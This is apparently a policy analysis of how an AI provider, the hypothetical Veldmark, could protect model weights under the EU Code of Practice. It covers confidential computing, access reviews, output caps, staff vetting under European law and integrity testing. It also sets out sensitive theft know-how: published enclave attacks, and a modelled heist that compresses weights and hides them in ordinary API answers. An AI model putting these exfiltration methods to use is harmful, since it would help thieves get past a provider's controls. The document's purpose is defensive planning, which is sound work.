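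The provider therefore has to put the inspections in its contract. Veldmark could ask its cloud company to search the relevant halls for devices every month, report the results, and keep a list of everyone who can enter. It could also require the company to prove that it has destroyed any failed drives, and to admit an independent inspector at short notice. Large customers are more likely to get these terms. If the cloud company refuses, Veldmark can still keep control of the encryption keys, so the company's technicians can't read the stored copies. That doesn't replace the inspections, because the servers still have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

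## Protecting the weights while the model is running

Encryption protects weights in storage, but they must be decrypted for use. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI models, need code and data unencrypted in their memory while working on them. People and programs also need access to a running model, since engineers repair it, researchers study it and customers send it questions. Appendix 4 covers the running model in point (5) of part 4.2, on confidential computing, and in part 4.3, on the interfaces that lead to the weights.

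### How confidential computing works

The listed measure is "confidential computing as appropriate", using hardware-based and attested trusted execution environments. Such an environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the rest of the computer can't read. A provider would typically use one like this:

1. The server's main processor encrypts a region of memory with a key that the host's operating system and the cloud company's staff don't have.
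2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software in that region and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU signs a similar report about itself.
3. The provider's key store checks both signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. This proof of what is running is called attestation.
4. If everything matches, the key store sends the enclave the key to the weights.
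5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

Unlike a Trusted Platform Module alone, an enclave should keep the key from an attacker who has taken over the running server, even one with administrator rights.

### Current chips and their slowdowns

Nvidia introduced the first commercial version of confidential computing for GPUs with its H100 generation. It works only with a main processor that has its own enclave, such as those from Intel and AMD. On the H100 machine that Gu and colleagues tested, confidential mode covered one GPU at a time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight of the newer B200 chips, with encrypted connections between them.

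Eight B200 GPUs may still be too few, because together they have 1.46 TB of usable memory (183 GB each) and Veldmark 3 takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight. Veldmark could shrink each weight to one byte or spread the model over two servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure a two-server setup, but they expect it to be harder because confidential mode blocks the fastest kind of transfer between servers.

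Measured slowdowns from confidential computing range from under 1% to almost 40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that an H100 lost 4–8% of its throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on the same type of chip, measured relative to the slower, confidential speed. Relative to normal speed, the losses are about 15% and 17%.

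| Study | Hardware and task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100, answering requests | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, answering requests at a fixed rate | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, adapted software | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

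The two rows for a single B200 suggest that the penalty depends more on the software than on the chip. It also depends on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's H200 the penalty shrinks as batches and inputs get larger. On eight B200s, it rose to about 14% when answers were short.

None of these studies tested whether the enclave was secure. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off.

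If Veldmark lost 3% of its throughput, it would have to add 7 servers to its 200 to serve the same number of customers. It would have to add 36 if it lost 15%, and 108 if it lost 35%. A provider that tries confidential computing with standard software could easily conclude that it costs too much.

### Published weaknesses

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from enclaves. Both require the attacker to install a device inside the machine, so they are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. They exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, and fixing this requires new hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting large models, leaves physical attacks out of scope.

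This gap is a problem for a company that rents its servers, because one reason to use an enclave is to keep the cloud company's staff away from the weights, and a rogue technician could install such a device. The enclave's protection therefore depends on the physical inspections in point (6) of part 4.2.

Nvidia's system also depends on the main processor's enclave, and researchers have found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions. An attacker who breaks into that enclave also undermines the GPU's protection. Updates from the manufacturers can fix many of these flaws if the provider installs them promptly. Gu and colleagues add that most of Nvidia's design is closed and hard to inspect, so a provider has to trust much of it without being able to check it.

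Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that exposes its memory, or an employee gets a malicious version onto the approved list, the key store will still release the key.

### What "as appropriate" leaves to the signatory

A signatory that decides confidential computing isn't appropriate still has to prevent unauthorised access to the running weights in another way.

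Veldmark's argument that confidential computing is inappropriate is strongest for training, where the slowdown is 10–13% even with good settings and confidential mode disables the tools engineers use to see in detail what a GPU is doing. Veldmark would struggle to make that argument for the service it runs for customers on rented servers, where its case is weakest. A well-adapted system there may lose only a few per cent of its speed, and the cloud company's technicians are among the insiders a Security Goal must cover.

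Industry support makes confidential computing harder to dismiss. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that sell AI security services, report that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, Anthropic has co-published a white paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's framework mentions the technique for its highest-risk models. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept, and the leading providers seem to accept confidential computing.

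Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems. Companies still have trouble managing keys at scale, monitoring a system they can't look into, and investigating incidents inside an enclave. A signatory could reasonably cite these problems in its schedule for introducing confidential computing, but they are a poor reason for not having one.

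### Purpose-built hardware

Gekker and colleagues doubt that enclaves can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Even the best enclaves rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The researchers propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to answer a prompt. If someone tried to open it, it would detect the tampering and erase its secrets.

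Hardware security modules do something similar for encryption keys, but they contain fairly simple chips, whereas this device would need the power of a full GPU. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years for making the casing resistant to attacks by states, and predicts that the complete module will take several years. It suggests aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

Veldmark can't rely on this device in its plans because it needs protection against such states at tier 3. With task length doubling every four months, that tier comes about nine months after tier 2. Even the optimistic estimate for the casing is twice that long. RAND's isolated data centres, which use existing technology, are a more realistic option for a tier 3 model.

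### Who and what may reach the weights

An enclave keeps out anything without permission to access the weights, and part 4.3 limits who gets that permission and what they can do with it. Under point (1), a signatory explicitly authorises only the software and people that need access, enforces this through multi-factor authentication, and checks it at least every six months. Software can't enter a code from a phone, so its nearest equivalent to multi-factor authentication is probably a digital certificate combined with attestation.

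If Veldmark relies on the half-yearly check alone to remove access, people could keep access they don't need for up to six months. Suppose 60 people can reach the weights, and two of them leave or move to other work each month. By the next check, 12 people, a fifth of the list, would have access they don't need. Veldmark should withdraw access on the day someone leaves or changes jobs and use the check to catch anyone it missed. For each person, the check should establish why they need access and when they last used it. A manager who approves all 60 names with one click would arguably comply with the wording of the requirement, but wouldn't find anyone whose access should be removed.

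Half-yearly checks suit AI agents even less. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies designed their access systems for people with stable roles, while agents may be short-lived. An agent that runs for an hour will probably never appear in a half-yearly check. The provider would instead have to review the rules that allow such agents to start and what those rules let them access.

Point (2) requires a review of any software interface with access to the weights, because a carelessly written error message or debugging log can reveal more of a computer's memory than the programmer intended. A security team or automated tools can carry out the review, which must meet at least the highest standard the company uses for its other sensitive code. A company whose reviews are all lax could therefore review this code laxly too, unless its Security Goal required more. The amount of code is also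 growing. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI wrote about half of Google's new code by early 2026, and human review is becoming a bottleneck. Keeping the programs that access the weights few and short would help, because people could still read them properly.

Point (4) limits the number of people with "non-hardened" access, which presumably means access without restrictions such as output limits. The Code doesn't give a number, but RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the full weights is a sensible yardstick.

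While the Code's security rules restrict access to the model, its testing rules require signatories to give evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also consider the security risks of this access and protect the evaluations accordingly. They can meet both requirements by giving evaluators a restricted interface that lets them study the model's internal calculations without being able to copy its weights.

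### Stealing the file and imitating the model

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models typically perform significantly worse than the original.

Part 4.3 addresses theft of the weights file. Its four objectives all concern access to the weights, or the accounts and people with that access, but someone who imitates the model using its answers may be a paying customer. Output limits designed to stop the theft of a large file also do little against imitation. A million answers of 500 words each take up about 3 GB at six bytes per word, less than a third of a 10 GB daily cap. Purpose-built hardware wouldn't solve this either, because it still has to give answers. Gekker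 and colleagues call imitation an open problem.

The distinction isn't absolute. A 2024 study cited by Brown and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a model's weights using only its public interface. The review under point (2) should look for leaks of this kind. One possible precaution is to return only the most likely next words, not the full list of probabilities.

### Two terabytes at ten gigabytes a day

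Point (3) aims to reduce the risk that weights leave through an interface, and the only method it gives as an example is output rate limiting. Rate limiting helps because an attacker who has got past every other control still has to move a very large file. If the only way out is capped at 10 GB a day, copying 2 TB takes 200 days, which gives the provider time to notice.

That calculation applies only if the thief wants an exact copy. Brown and colleagues show that a thief can steal a heavily compressed, damaged copy and repair it with further training. They claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Compressing the 2 TB model 16 times shrinks it to 125 GB, which takes 12.5 days to steal, and compressing it 100 times reduces that to two days.

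The evidence for the lower figure is fairly good but comes from a very small model, and the higher figure is much less certain. Brown and colleagues tested their method on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model tested | Compression | MMLU score, original and repaired copy | Days to copy 2 TB at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 14 times | 56.5% and 54.9% | 14 |
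| 1.5 billion weights | 28 times | 56.5% and 48.4% | 7 |
| 7 billion weights | 5 times | 70.5% and 65.5% | 38 |
| 7 billion weights | 11 times | 70.5% and 48.5% | 19 |

The paper's "16 times" corresponds to the first row, where the exact ratio is 13.9. The larger model degraded more, but it also got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink by a factor of 160, based on the size of the errors in its weights rather than full tests of its abilities. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a model with a trillion weights. A provider should still plan for a factor of 16, because thieves can improve their methods and don't have to publish them.

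Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a service like GPT-4. They assume that the attacker already controls the server and can read the decrypted weights, but isn't physically present. The provider inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the data in ordinary answers to accounts it controls. It has up to 200,000 accounts, can use up to a tenth of each answer and compresses the model 32 times. The provider has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. The time needed is the compressed size divided by the amount of hidden data that gets out per day. For a model of 3.6 TB, the upper values give these results:

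| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of success without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% and 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4% and 99.98% |

One image a day speeds up the theft even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers. They acknowledge weaknesses in their model of the theft. In particular, the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the attacker moves, whereas a real provider would probably notice 200,000 busy accounts sooner than 200.

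They tested three defences:

- Training the model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress.
- Regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, should stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen at different times. But the researchers could undo this cheaply for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
- A hidden watermark recorded when and where a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to add to one layer and survived further training. They didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

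They recommend the watermark as effective and cheap. If Veldmark marked each of its 239 copies differently, it could tell which one had leaked. But a watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it doesn't help if the thief never lets anyone else see the model.

### How low the cap has to be

A cap is useful only if the provider notices the theft before it is complete. If the daily chance of noticing is *p*, the chance of noticing within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 1%, Veldmark has an 87% chance of catching a theft that takes 200 days but only a 12% chance if compression cuts the time to 12.5 days. To have a 95% chance of catching the theft of a 125 GB file in time, it would need these caps:

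| Daily chance of noticing | Days needed | Highest cap per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.04 GB |
| 1% | 299 | 0.4 GB |
| 5% | 59 | 2.1 GB |
| 10% | 29 | 4.3 GB |

A cap of 10 GB a day would be low enough only if Veldmark had at least a 21% chance of noticing each day. Better detection therefore lets a provider set a higher cap.

Most of these caps would severely disrupt the service if they applied to all outgoing traffic. If Veldmark has a million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, it sends out 30 GB of ordinary answers a day. A total cap of 2.1 GB would block 93% of them.

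Veldmark can instead limit the part of the traffic that a thief could use. Suppose the servers can send out only text answers, and an attacker controls 2,000 of the million accounts and can hide data in a tenth of each answer. The attacker could then get out only 6 MB per day, so stealing 125 GB would take 57 years. This works only if large amounts of data can't leave another way, so backup connections and engineers' remote logins need low caps too. Most customers wouldn't notice such limits, but limits on each account would first affect those who run AI agents all day.

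The cap would restrict researchers more. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, recording the internal calculations produces about 2 MB of data per token, or 2 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens. Under a cap of 2.1 GB a day, a research team could take out the data for only one such text daily, so it would have to do its analysis inside the protected cluster and take out only the results. Outside evaluators would have to do the same, and setting this up would use some of their evaluation time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 working days.

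## Vetting, training and testing staff within European law

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop an engineer whose job is to change the weights, so the provider has to decide whether to trust that engineer. Three measures in Appendix 4 are relevant to that decision. Signatories carry out background checks and train staff to recognise and report insider threats under part 4.4, and carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" under point (4) of part 4.5.

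Vetting, training and testing staff can all involve collecting personal information, and European law limits what an employer may collect. An American company can often buy a criminal-record report on a job applicant who consents, but in several EU countries this would be illegal even with consent.

### What the Code leaves open

The background checks cover employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" read or write access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that manage this access. Administrators of the login system need checks too, because they can grant access to an accomplice. "Might reasonably obtain" could include a researcher who is likely to join the training team next year. If 60 people at Veldmark have access to the weights, the company may have to check 100 or more.

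The Code doesn't specify what a check covers, but other schemes do. The UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard BPSS Policy* (2024) covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions (those a person must still disclose). EU aviation law goes further. According to the Austrian transport ministry (BMK), a standard check covers identity, criminal records in every country of residence, and all jobs, training and gaps, going back at least five years. An enhanced check adds intelligence and other relevant information held by the authorities.

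Aviation checks also expire. In Luxembourg, enhanced checks are valid for 12 months and standard ones for 36, according to Guichet.lu's *Background checks by the Grand Ducal Police*. The Code sets no interval for repeating checks. Its objective concerns insiders "attempting to gain work-related access", which suggests a single check before someone gets access. But an honest recruit may run into debt or fall out with the company years later, so a provider that checks people only once needs other ways to meet its Security Goal.

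The vague wording also helps providers in Europe. A check of someone's identity, qualifications and references is a background check even if it leaves out criminal records, so a signatory that can't lawfully look at those records can still carry out the listed measure. It then has to consider whether the check is good enough to achieve the objective.

### A legal basis for each check

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data only on one of the six legal bases in Article 6. One basis is compliance with a legal obligation, but the Code is voluntary. Article 55 of the AI Act is binding, but it requires only "adequate" cybersecurity and doesn't mention checks on people. The Act also leaves EU data protection law intact.

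For ordinary checks, a provider can usually rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. The interest must be genuine, the check must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. Calling a former employer about an engineer who will have write access should pass this test. Reading ten years of the engineer's private social media posts would probably fail, because references and an interview reveal more about the engineer's suitability for the job and are less intrusive.

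Consent is also one of the six bases, but it is a weak one for employers because it must be freely given, and an applicant who refuses a check can expect to be turned down. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and the provider would then have to stop using the data. German law requires employers to consider the employee's dependence on the job when judging whether consent was voluntary, as activeMind.legal's *Data protection for employees under German law* explains. Consent is more credible if the employee gains something or shares the employer's interest, as with workplace safety, but an engineer gains little from a background check.

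Using criminal records requires a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and must also comply with Article 10. Article 10 allows their use only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. Neither a legitimate interest nor consent can replace that authorisation.

A company can break this rule even when the record is clean. In 2022, Spain's data protection authority fined a company EUR 2 million for collecting certificates that showed people had no criminal record, according to Morrison Foerster's *Shielding Your Company*. The authority treated the certificates as data about convictions, and Spanish law didn't authorise the company to collect them. Morrison Foerster also reports a fine in Italy and a sanction in France for using criminal records without a legal basis.

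Most fines over employee data are smaller than the Spanish one. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Employment* (2025) counts 162 fines, worth more than EUR 355 million in total. One Dutch fine accounts for EUR 290 million of this, and the other 161 average about EUR 400,000. A large AI company could easily afford a fine of that size, but an authority can also order the company to stop the checks and delete the results.

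Article 35 requires an employer to assess the impact on people's rights before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to those rights. Vetting 60 people may not pose a high risk by itself. A programme that combines vetting, monitoring and integrity tests probably does, because regulators treat systematic monitoring and employees' weak bargaining position as signs of high risk. Veldmark should therefore do a single assessment of the whole programme, with advice from its data protection officer.

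Article 88 of the GDPR lets each member state add its own rules on employees' data, provided those rules protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights. This is the main reason a provider can't use the same form in every European office.

### Whether EU security law fills the gap

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) comes closest to a general duty to vet technology staff. It requires the companies it covers to verify employees' backgrounds "to the extent feasible" if their role makes this necessary. Each company must decide in advance which roles need verification and complete it before someone starts in one of them. According to a recital, verification may include checks of criminal records or past professional duties.

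The regulation applies to companies such as cloud providers, data centre operators and social networks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, repeats this list in its non-binding guidance. Developing an AI model doesn't by itself bring a company under the regulation, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are covered as cloud providers. The regulation gives them a firmer basis for identity and reference checks because it creates a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR.

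It is doubtful whether the regulation also satisfies Article 10. Although it is EU law and the recital mentions criminal records, recitals don't create powers, and the binding text requires companies to take account of "the applicable laws" when they verify someone. The regulation also lacks the safeguards that Article 10 requires, such as limits on who may see a record and how long the company may keep it. The safer reading is that a cloud company still needs national law to authorise a criminal-record check. The company doesn't have to break one law to comply with the other, because the European Commission lets companies document why a requirement isn't feasible.

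The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive has better safeguards. Under Article 14, operators of essential services may ask the authorities to check people who hold or are applying for sensitive roles, including those with remote access. A check must at least confirm the person's identity and look for convictions relevant to the position. It must also be "strictly limited to what is necessary".

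This directive rarely helps an AI provider. A member state must first designate the company as a critical entity, and the directive exempts cloud and data centre companies from the chapter that contains Article 14, unless national law goes further. A company that holds the weights of a model capable of attacking power stations therefore usually can't ask the state to vet its staff, although a power station operator can do so for its control-room staff.

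### Germany, France and the Netherlands

Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets employers use personal data they need for hiring or employment, and DATUREX's translation shows that the section also covers job applicants. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the section as the country's use of Article 88.

Germany has no data protection law specifically about criminal records in employment. Two German lawyers quoted by DataGuidance think section 26 may cover these records, but warn that the labour courts are strict. In practice, an employer may ask about convictions relevant to the job. For someone with access to model weights, these would include data theft and espionage but not drink-driving. Requiring an official certificate of conduct is harder to justify because it can list unrelated offences.

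A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes section 26 less reliable. The court held that a national rule doesn't qualify under Article 88 if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. The wording of the rule in that case, from the state of Hesse, closely matches the main sentence of section 26. An employer that can't rely on section 26 can still use Article 6 for ordinary checks, but it has no such fallback for criminal records.

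French law is stricter in practice. Individuals can obtain an extract from their own criminal record, but an employer can't obtain it for them and needs specific legal authority to collect it from staff. The law gives employers this authority for some jobs, such as work with children, but no such law covers AI engineers. Under the Labour Code, questions to applicants must also have a direct and necessary link to the job, and the employer has to tell applicants beforehand which methods it will use to assess them.

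In France, a company doing sensitive research can also ask the state to designate a restricted zone under the national scheme that protects scientific and technical assets. The responsible ministry must then approve anyone who wants access to the zone, including its computer systems. The state therefore checks staff without the provider seeing anyone's record. This also gives the French government a say in staffing, which an American provider may not want.

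In the Netherlands, the state offers a certificate of conduct called the VOG. The employer describes the risks of the role, such as access to confidential data, and the applicant requests the certificate. A government agency compares the applicant's record with those risks and decides whether to issue it. The employer never sees the record. However, the agency usually looks back only four years, so a certificate doesn't show that someone has never committed a relevant offence.

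| | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Questions about relevant convictions | Barred unless a law allows it for the job | State certificate for the role |
| What the employer learns | The applicant's answers | Nothing | Whether the state issued the certificate |
| Staff representatives | Must agree to questionnaires, selection rules and monitoring | Employer informs them about recruitment methods and consults them on monitoring | Must agree to rules on staff data and monitoring |

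The Dutch system suits AI providers best because it gives them the information they need and discloses little else. Germany and France could introduce a similar system for people with access to the weights of systemic-risk models. Until they do, checks for the same job at the same company will differ between Germany, France and the Netherlands.

### Training people to report colleagues

Point (2) of part 4.4 requires training on recognising and reporting insider threats, but doesn't specify who attends, how often or what they learn. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 is a useful model even for providers it doesn't cover. It requires a repeated awareness programme that includes new employees, managers and, where appropriate, suppliers. People in security-relevant roles, including those who transfer into them, must get regular training that fits their job. The company must assess whether this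 training works.

Veldmark's course should describe actions rather than types of people. Staff can usefully report a colleague who asks for access without a reason, lends out a badge or copies files to a private laptop. If the course lists debt, foreign relatives or resentment of management as warning signs, the company will receive reports about people who have done nothing wrong. Such reports can also lead to discrimination claims. French law, for example, protects workers against discrimination based on their origin or nationality.

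A test at the end of the course can show whether it works. Veldmark could give staff ten short cases, six suspicious and four innocent, and count both missed threats and false alarms, since someone who reports all ten hasn't learned to recognise a threat.

Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2008 that works councils, which a workplace's employees elect, have a say in standard procedures that require employees to report misconduct by colleagues. Veldmark would therefore have to agree the reporting procedure with its works council in Munich before training anyone to use it.

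### What an integrity test could be

The Code doesn't define "personnel integrity testing". The term could mean at least four things:

| Possible test | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty questionnaire | Staff answer questions about their attitudes to theft | People can lie, and the questions can intrude on private life |
| Staged temptation | A tester posing as a buyer offers an engineer EUR 50,000 for the weights | It deceives people whom nobody suspects |
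| Test of a control | A tester asks an engineer to approve a copy without giving a reason | It finds carelessness more easily than disloyalty |
| Repeated vetting | The provider asks again about outside jobs and conflicts of interest | The limits on the original check still apply |

Tests of controls fit the Code better than tests of individual employees. The objective of point (4) is the "validation of insider threat security mitigations", so the provider has to find out whether its safeguards work. It can submit a bogus request to copy the weights and see whether the approval process blocks it, whereas a staged bribe would test one engineer's character.

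Human rights law also favours testing controls. The European Court of Human Rights has set out how national courts should judge monitoring at work. Its rulings bind states rather than companies, but a German or French court will apply them when an employee sues.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had recorded an engineer's messages on a chat account that he had set up for work. The transcript ran to 45 pages and included messages to his brother and fiancée. The company dismissed him for private use of its equipment. It had banned such use, but it hadn't told him in advance that it might read what he wrote. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy and listed six points that national courts should examine:

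- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring started;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether the employer read the content of messages;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- whether the employee had adequate safeguards.

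A log of who opened the weights, when, and how much data they moved should meet these standards if staff know about it. Reading engineers' private chats for signs of disloyalty would be much harder to defend, because the log is more direct evidence of whether anyone took the weights.

In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket found it was losing up to about EUR 25,000 a month and installed hidden cameras over its tills for ten days. It caught several cashiers stealing and dismissed them. The court accepted the secret filming because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious misconduct, the losses were large, and the filming was limited in time and place. It added that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify secret filming.

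Periodic integrity tests of all staff don't start from a suspicion, so *López Ribalda* gives little support for conducting them secretly. In Germany, section 26 also requires an employer to have documented reasons to suspect an employee before using that person's data to detect crimes. In France, the Court of Cassation ruled in 2012 that the postal service couldn't use evidence from rigged letters it had secretly planted to catch dishonest staff. Since December 2023, French courts have been able to admit unfairly obtained evidence if it is indispensable and its use is proportionate, but a provider can't base a routine testing programme on that exception.

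Veldmark can avoid most of these problems by announcing the programme but not the date of each test, as companies commonly do with practice phishing emails. It should publish results for the team as a whole and respond to a first mistake with training.

Testing a sample of staff will usually find a common weakness. Suppose three of Veldmark's 60 people would approve an improper request, and the company tests 20 at random. The chance of missing all three is (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58), or 29%, so Veldmark has a 71% chance of finding at least one. Testing a different 20 people every six months covers all 60 in three rounds. A spy who suspects a test will still pass, but only by following the rules.

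### AI tools that watch staff

A provider may want to use its own technology to look for disloyal employees. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Veldmark therefore can't use software that detects nervousness from an engineer's face or voice. Relying on the safety exception to prevent theft would be hard to justify, because the recitals give therapeutic use as their example of an exception, which is very different from protecting company property.

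The Act also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban's wording isn't limited to the police, although people usually discuss it in that context. It is therefore risky for any employer to use a tool that labels an engineer a likely thief because of a personality profile. An alert about a 2 TB transfer to an unknown device isn't such a prediction, because it is based on something that has already happened.

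Tools between these extremes may be "high-risk" under the Act. The category includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, which probably covers software that gives each employee an insider-risk score. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for this category to December 2027.

The postponement makes little practical difference in Germany. According to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), the duty under the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, but German law gives a works council rights whenever an AI system can monitor behaviour or performance. The council can also bring in an expert to assess the AI, and German law presumes that it needs one.

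### Whistleblowers

An employee who copies internal safety reports for the AI Office can look much like a spy, because both collect confidential files, hide what they are doing and send the files outside the company.

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, provided that they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may go to an authority without telling the company first. The directive protects them for going to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or there is an imminent danger to the public.

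If a company dismisses someone after a protected report and the person sues, the company must prove that it had another reason. A confidentiality clause doesn't remove this protection, but it doesn't excuse someone who commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to obtain documents.

The Code says that one sign of a healthy risk culture is that signatories do not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. A signatory whose insider-threat team punishes such a worker could therefore fall short of one Commitment while trying to meet another.

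Whistleblowers rarely need the weights, because a few pages of documents can show that a company ignored a dangerous test result, whereas a thief wants hundreds of gigabytes. Veldmark can therefore respond to unauthorised copying of weights immediately and automatically. When someone copies documents, it should have a lawyer outside the security team review the case before anyone questions or disciplines the employee. It should also avoid recording visits to its own reporting channel or the AI Office's, because the records would identify people who have a right to confidentiality.

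### An engineer in Munich and a contractor in Paris

Suppose Veldmark employs 300 people in Munich, who have elected a works council, and 80 in Paris. An engineer in Munich is moving from the product team to the training team. A contractor in Paris, who works for an IT services company, will maintain the training software. Both need write access to Veldmark 3's weights.

In Munich, Veldmark first needs the works council's agreement to a standard vetting questionnaire, a rule about which convictions disqualify someone, and any system that can monitor the engineer. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The engineer's move may also count as a transfer that requires the council's consent. Settling the general rules could take months, so Veldmark should negotiate one agreement for all roles with access to weights well before it needs to fill any of them.

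In Paris, Veldmark consults the staff committee before it introduces any monitoring. The IT services company is the contractor's employer, so it should carry out the vetting and tell the contractor beforehand what it will check. Veldmark can require this in the contract and ask the company to confirm the results without sending copies of the documents. Veldmark can't use the company to get round French law, because the company has no more right to the contractor's criminal record than Veldmark does.

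| Check | Engineer in Munich | Contractor in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and qualifications | Yes | Yes, through the IT company |
| References from past jobs | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice |
| EU sanctions lists | Yes | Yes |
| Outside jobs and conflicts of interest | Yes, if relevant to the role | Yes, if relevant to the role |
| Criminal record | Questions about relevant convictions, under the agreed rules | No |
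| Debts and credit history | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify |
| Private social media | No | No |

Veldmark's Security Goal covers agents placed by states. To guard against them, Veldmark should judge each person's role and circumstances, for instance by asking everyone about paid work for a foreign government, rather than exclude everyone from certain countries. French law forbids discrimination by nationality, and German law forbids discrimination by ethnic origin, which a blanket rule about nationality can easily involve.

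Veldmark knows less about the contractor than about the engineer, so it should let the contractor do less alone. The contractor can write changes to the weights or the training software for a Veldmark employee to review and apply, so the contractor doesn't need write access. If that is too slow, Veldmark can require a second person to approve every change and provide a locked-down workstation from which nobody can copy files.

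A second approver can do more for security than another vetting check. If one person in 50 would help a thief, the chance that two people chosen at random would both help is about one in 2,500. This works only if the system picks the second person, because a thief would choose someone willing to help.

Veldmark has still carried out a background check on the contractor, so it can argue that it has the listed measure in place. It would be sensible to tell the AI Office what the check left out and how the other controls make up for it.

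### Whether vetting and testing prevent theft

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether these measures stop people from stealing weights. Too few leaks are publicly known to compare companies that vet thoroughly with those that don't, so the evidence comes from other kinds of insider crime.

The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases in which current or former employees sabotaged computer systems between 1996 and 2002. They reported in 2005 that 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, so a criminal-record check would have found nothing on the other 70%. Brame and colleagues (2012) estimated that about 30% of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23. The comparison is crude because the two studies cover different groups of people, but it gives no sign that saboteurs are more likely than other Americans to have been arrested.

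Research on integrity tests mostly concerns written questionnaires. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined 104 studies of how well such tests predict behaviour at work. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the tests scored 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct but 0.15 when the evidence came from company records. People who admit to dishonest attitudes on a test may also be more willing to admit misconduct, which would inflate the higher figure. Most of the misconduct studied was far more ordinary than espionage.

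Even a much better test would mostly flag honest people. Suppose one of Veldmark's 60 people plans to steal the weights, and a questionnaire flags 80% of thieves and 15% of everyone else. It would flag about nine honest employees (59 × 0.15) and miss the thief one time in five. Veldmark would have to investigate about ten people or ignore the results.

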